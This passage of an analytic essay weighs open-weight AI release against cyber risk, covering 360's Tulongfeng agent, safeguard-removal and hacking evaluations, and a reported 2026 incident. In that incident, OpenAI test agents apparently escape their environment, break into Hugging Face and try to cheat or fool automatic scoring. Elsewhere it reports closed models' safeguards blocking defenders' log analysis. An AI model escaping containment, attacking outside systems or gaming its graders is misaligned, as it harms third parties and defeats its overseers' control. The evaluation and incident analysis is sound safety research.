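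### Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen

360's answer to Mythos is Tulongfeng (图龙锋), an agent that searches software for flaws. Zhou launched it at the same conference as its companion, Yitianzhen (仪天阵), which handles defence. Yitianzhen examines alerts from a network, decides which ones matter and coordinates the response, a job mostly done by human analysts until now. It puts into practice Zhou's proposal to have AI systems police other AI systems.

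Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20–30% behind American ones in basic capability, according to Quartz. He said that 360 made up the difference through engineering. It combined models with its experts' experience and its records of past flaws, and had several agents work together. He compared Mythos to a "genius hacker" and Tulongfeng to a professional team and considered the two equal in ability.

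If he is right, there is less reason to treat an open model that is somewhat less capable than the best as safe, because a criminal group could also build tools around it. Few groups, though, have 360's experts or its two decades of security data.

360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws by the launch, in open-source code, operating systems, office software and platforms for AI agents. Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%, and the national vulnerability database had classed several as high-risk, according to 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos应对新风险* (2026), which carries a corporate publicity disclaimer. The others may still be real, since checking takes time, but Quartz noted that Reuters could not verify the figures.

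In September the company put the total since June at more than 10,000, including previously unknown flaws in Windows and Office, according to a later publicity text on 财经网. It gave no new count of confirmed flaws and did not say how many had been fixed, which matters more for safety.

### Panshi Zhidun

360 did not publish Tulongfeng or put it on general sale at the launch. It set up a partner programme called Panshi Zhidun (磐石之盾, roughly "rock-solid shield"), which gives first access to operators of critical infrastructure and to important companies in *xinchuang* (信创), China's effort to replace foreign technology with its own. The first members included the chipmakers Phytium, Hygon and Biren, the operating-system developers Kylin and UnionTech, the database company Dameng, and China Mobile's cloud business, according to 中华网's *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026).

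There is a good safety reason for giving the tool first to companies that make operating systems and databases. They can write the patches themselves, so they can repair their products before attackers find the same flaws. Giving it to everyone at once would remove that head start.

Zhou took as his example Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies and infrastructure operators access to Mythos for defence. He accepted that such a tool should go to a chosen group first, but objected that Glasswing excluded Chinese companies. He praised the Americans as astute for creating it and said China needed a similar system.

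### Principle and practice

In June, Zhou compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon. In October, speaking to Liu Xiangming, he criticized Americans who liken open source to nuclear proliferation. Yet Panshi Zhidun follows the principle of non-proliferation by keeping a dangerous capability among approved holders for as long as possible.

On the most charitable reading, Zhou wants general models open and attack tools restricted. 360's record fits this well. It has released models for chat, mathematics and reasoning, which have many harmless uses, and restricted an agent whose main purpose is to find ways into other people's software. On this reading, he can reasonably object when Americans treat every open model as a weapon. But Zhou is not known to have stated such a rule, so this is an inference from what his company does.

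A commercial explanation fits the record just as well. 360 gives away small general models, for which Alibaba and DeepSeek already offer strong free alternatives, and keeps closed the security products it sells. The 2024 security model supports this explanation, because 360 tied it to its own products even though Zhou presented it as a defensive upgrade and did not call it too dangerous to publish.

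Even if Zhou did hold the charitable rule, his own account of Mythos shows that it would be hard to apply. He said in June that Anthropic had set out to build a model to help programmers write and maintain code. To make that code safer, he said, the company taught the model to look for flaws, and the model then learned to write attacks as well. By his account, a general coding model became what he calls a weapon without its developer intending it.

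As open general models improve, the same could happen to them. A rule based on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer intended, would avoid this problem. It would also bring Zhou's position close to that of Seger and colleagues, because it would sometimes require keeping a general model closed.

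## Experiments and incidents that test the argument

A release rule based on a model's capabilities requires a way to measure them. Since 2025, developers, universities and government institutes have tried to do this. They have learned a good deal about how capable open models are and how easily their safeguards can be removed, but much less about how much harm results.

### Worst-case testing

OpenAI ran one of the most direct tests in 2025, before it released its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as a well-equipped malicious user and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave the model web access and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they used "capture the flag" exercises,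 in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden data.

Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which fell below the level that OpenAI's risk framework labels "High". On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

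This is close to what both sides of the dispute had asked for. Seger and colleagues wanted tests to account for fine-tuning, and Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know what a release adds to existing risk. But if developers only compare each new model with existing open ones, and each is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes. After ten releases, open models may be far more dangerous than any single comparison suggested. A fixed limit such as "High" avoids this problem, provided the developer doesn't move it. OpenAI both set the limit and judged its own model against it.

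### Removing safeguards

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, built TamperBench, a tool that simulates a range of attacks on open models' safeguards in a standard way. They tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the safeguards of all 21, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor on the team, warned that a capable model without safeguards could do harm "in ways a single person could never manage manually".

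Her warning depends on the model being "capable". The experiment measured whether safeguards can be removed, and a weak model without safeguards may still be of little use to a criminal.

Safeguards also fail while a model's developer still controls it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. The developer of a closed model can repair the weakness afterwards, but once one person has removed an open model's safeguards, they can share the altered copy with everyone else.

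A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this filtering gives open-weight models tamper-resistant safeguards. As with 360's own data filtering, an attacker would first have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

Filtering doesn't stop a user who already has a dangerous document from showing it to the model and asking for help with it. Hacking is also hard to filter out because it uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming, as Zhou's account of Mythos illustrates. Filtering therefore looks more useful for biology than for hacking, and biology is also where openness is hardest to defend.

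### Tests of Chinese open models

The 2026 dispute centres on GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's general ability similar to that of a closed American model released six months earlier.

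CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when testers added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, which testers presented without any malicious framing. The safeguards seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on the work itself. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

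GLM-5.2 did well on one measure, resistance to agent hijacking. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an e-mail or document that it reads, but none of the publicly available attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. This resistance protects the model's users but doesn't stop them from using it to harm others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described open models as far behind on safety, which is fair for exploit development and biology but too sweeping for the rest of CAISI's results. However, CAISI left the model's own safeguards in place throughout, and it described its results as a lower bound because people who run the model themselves can remove those safeguards.

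The UK AI Security Institute measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and a closed model from just under seven months earlier on the network. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A long run on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

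UK AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. This supports giving defenders early access, as Anthropic and 360 have both done, but the gap is getting shorter.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap further. The two institutes tested it together before its weights were released and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But it never ran arbitrary code on the target in the 41 browser tasks, which the strongest models did in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

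These comparisons measure the models' ability, not how much of it a criminal could get. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had deliberately left a way in. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody gave it access and told it to.

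On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) rated its hacking ability close to that of the leading American models. Three days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which quotes him, suggested that the threat might not justify the level of alarm, citing Kimi K3's failure on the browser tasks.

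Kimi K3 is a poor guide to a later model that Z.ai considered dangerous enough to delay. The timing also fits the trend that UK AISI measured, in which open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, so an open equivalent would arrive between August and November. UK AISI had cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat those advances. Brockman's company competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own decision gives his warning some support. By delaying, an open-weight developer accepted that a model's abilities can be a reason to hold it back, at least briefly, though two weeks leaves little time to repair software.

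Independent tests like these are still uncommon. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, found hundreds of public tests of what models can do but almost nothing systematic on whether they are safe. Access to the weights also doesn't guarantee that testers will find a model's faults. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and that much of their use in the American economy is hard to track. The committee also argued for building American alternatives, so its interest goes beyond safety.

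### The Hugging Face incident

Supporters of openness found their best real-world example in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

On 8 July the agents began escaping from their test environment onto the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, did a smaller part. The agents were trying to pass the exercises by cheating. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. Zhou has described similar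 cheating in 360's own tests.

Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with the help of AI models that sort its security alerts. Its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attackers had done. They first tried closed models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's.

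The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys it mentioned, inside the company.

The accounts differ on who discovered the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had found the activity internally. According to its technical report, however, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and it connected the alert to the break-in on 20 July. Its staff had traced suspicious activity to the same exercises on 27 June and decided not to stop them. So OpenAI did find the activity on its own network, but only after Hugging Face had detected and contained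 the break-in.

OpenAI and the outside researchers also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI said the agents were after the solutions to the exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The researchers estimated that about 700 agents took part. They relied heavily on AI to read the records and warned that it was often unreliable. Either motive would make this a case of the failure that worries Zhou most, and it happened inside a closed developer.

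The incident is good evidence for two parts of the safety argument: defenders need capable tools, and they sometimes need to run them locally. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* went further and called the incident a clear example of how open models increase safety. Hugging Face was more careful, although hosting open models is its business. It advised defenders to have a capable local model ready before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

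Its caution was justified. GLM-5.2 sped up one company's response to one attack. Judging whether releasing the model reduced risk overall would require comparing that benefit with whatever harm other people did with the same weights, which nobody has counted. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would work with attack code. That helps attackers just as much, and CAISI had recorded it as a weakness in the model's safeguards.

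Defenders might also have got much of the benefit without open weights. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a programme, it might have finished the analysis just as quickly, but it would have had to send sensitive data to another company.

The incident is also weak evidence of how well closed models' safeguards work against criminals, because OpenAI had turned some safeguards off. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product set-up could reduce the agents' tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. This supports Zhou's proposal to use models to police other models, though the protection works only if the operator turns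 it on.

OpenAI could at least withdraw the research model that led the attack, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that two members of Congress had by then introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Z.ai could not shut down the copies of GLM-5.2 that other people have downloaded.

### Recorded misuse

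There is little firm evidence that criminals have used open-weight models to break into computers. A consultant at GuidePoint Security said that within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking. The discussions show interest in using the model this way but don't establish that anyone did.

A better-documented case involves closed models. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* examines files that an attacker left on a hijacked server. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for most of the attacks and OpenAI's Codex for a few. This supports Xue Lan's view that closing models does not keep out everyone who intends harm.

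Known cases will tend to involve closed models even if criminals use open and closed models equally, because the developer of a closed model keeps records of what its customers do, while an open model running on a criminal's own computer leaves no records with its developer. Victims often can't tell which kind was used. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know whether its attacker had used an open model or a closed one. The OALABS researchers had their evidence only because the server's owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning up.

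### Finding and fixing flaws

So far, defenders have not repaired flaws as fast as AI finds them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%.

The true rate may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger does not yet show as fixed. The rate is also not directly comparable with the 90% break-even point in the earlier worked example, which assumed that attackers needed ten days to exploit a flaw. But the backlog built up under favourable conditions, since the model was closed and its developer reported flaws to maintainers. If an equally capable open model had been available, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while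 the maintainers worked through the list.

This is a strong reason to delay the release of an open model as capable as Mythos, but a weaker reason to restrict GLM-5.2, which finds and exploits far fewer vulnerabilities. Open models might also speed up repair, since maintainers could use them to write and test patches.

### Comparing tests with incidents

The tests and the incidents both show that AI hacking works outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company that was watching for intruders, so the evidence isn't limited to simulated networks without defenders, which might have exaggerated what models can do. The tests and incidents also both show that GLM-5.2 will work with attack code when asked.

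In an experiment, researchers give every model the same task and record how often it succeeds. This lets them compare an open model with a closed one, but it doesn't show how many people will use either to do harm. Incidents show real harm or benefit, but only in cases that somebody noticed and made public. An attack that fails because a defender used an open model to fix the flaw in time may never be recorded.
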